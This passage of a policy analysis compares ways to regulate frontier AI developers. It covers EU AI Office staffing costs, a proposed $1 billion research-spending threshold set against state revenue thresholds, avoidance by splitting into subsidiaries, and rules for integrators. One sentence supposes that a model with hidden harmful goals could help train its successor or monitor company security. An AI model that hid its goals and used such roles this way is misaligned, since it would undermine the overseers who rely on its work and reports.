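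Governments would also bear costs. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. Gardhouse and colleagues put basic pay for senior technical staff at the office at $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while METR offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. Even at the top of the EU range, 200 salaries would total only about $22 million a year, so the larger difficulty is persuading qualified people to accept that pay.

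### Regulating the company as a whole

Entity-based regulation would give the main duties to companies that can easily afford them. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold of $1 billion in research spending by a developer, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They would also consider a threshold based only on spending on computing power.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A drug usually stays as safe as when it left the factory, but a safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it mismanages its other business. An AI developer's mistakes can spread similarly. For example, a model with hidden harmful goals might help train its successor or monitor the company's security. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate how the company works as well as what its models can do.

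This approach covers internal use and systems made of many small models. It can also address dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method or a decision to abolish an internal safety committee. Regulators wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as new, because the company would report major changes in capability or risk, whatever it called them.

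The state laws already use company size, but only to decide which frontier developers bear heavier duties. Their revenue threshold and the proposed spending threshold would treat some companies very differently, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Company | Current state laws | $1 billion research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spending $5 billion a year on AI research, with every model below 10^26 operations | No duties | Covered |
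| New laboratory spending $1.5 billion, with one model above 10^26 but almost no revenue | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue that spends $300 million on AI research and trains one model above 10^26 | Full duties | Not covered |
| Small firm with a dangerous biological model below 10^26 | No duties | Not covered |
| Integrator with $2 billion in revenue that builds agents only from other firms' models | No duties | Not covered |

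The spending threshold is better at covering a rich laboratory that has little to sell yet, or a developer that trains very efficiently. It can also apply earlier, because it counts planned spending while the state laws use the previous year's revenue. But revenue is easier to verify. The sample wording for the spending threshold covers research aimed at a model with reasoning abilities "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, so accountants would have to decide which projects have that aim.

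A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research between two subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a manoeuvre would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The state laws address this by adding affiliates' revenues together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They are probably right if the aim is to keep covering the leading companies. But a fixed dollar threshold would also miss more dangerous capabilities as training becomes more efficient. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $167 million in a year, even if chips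 got no cheaper. A company spending well below the threshold could then reproduce what only the largest developers can do today.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier. If only a few firms had models that posed a serious biological risk, a second set of company-level rules might cover them. If many did, governments might consider strict limits on possessing or using powerful models, but these could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit that they don't have a very good answer for regulating the remaining risks.

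Integrators would need a measure of size other than AI research spending, because a company that spends almost nothing on research can still run agents in 500 hospitals. A legislature could count an integrator's customers, or its agents that can take irreversible actions without approval. A 20-person firm would then have light duties while it served one hospital, and heavier ones as it grew. This would spare most start-ups the fixed costs of compliance, but patients would get less protection when the firm served one hospital than when it served 500.
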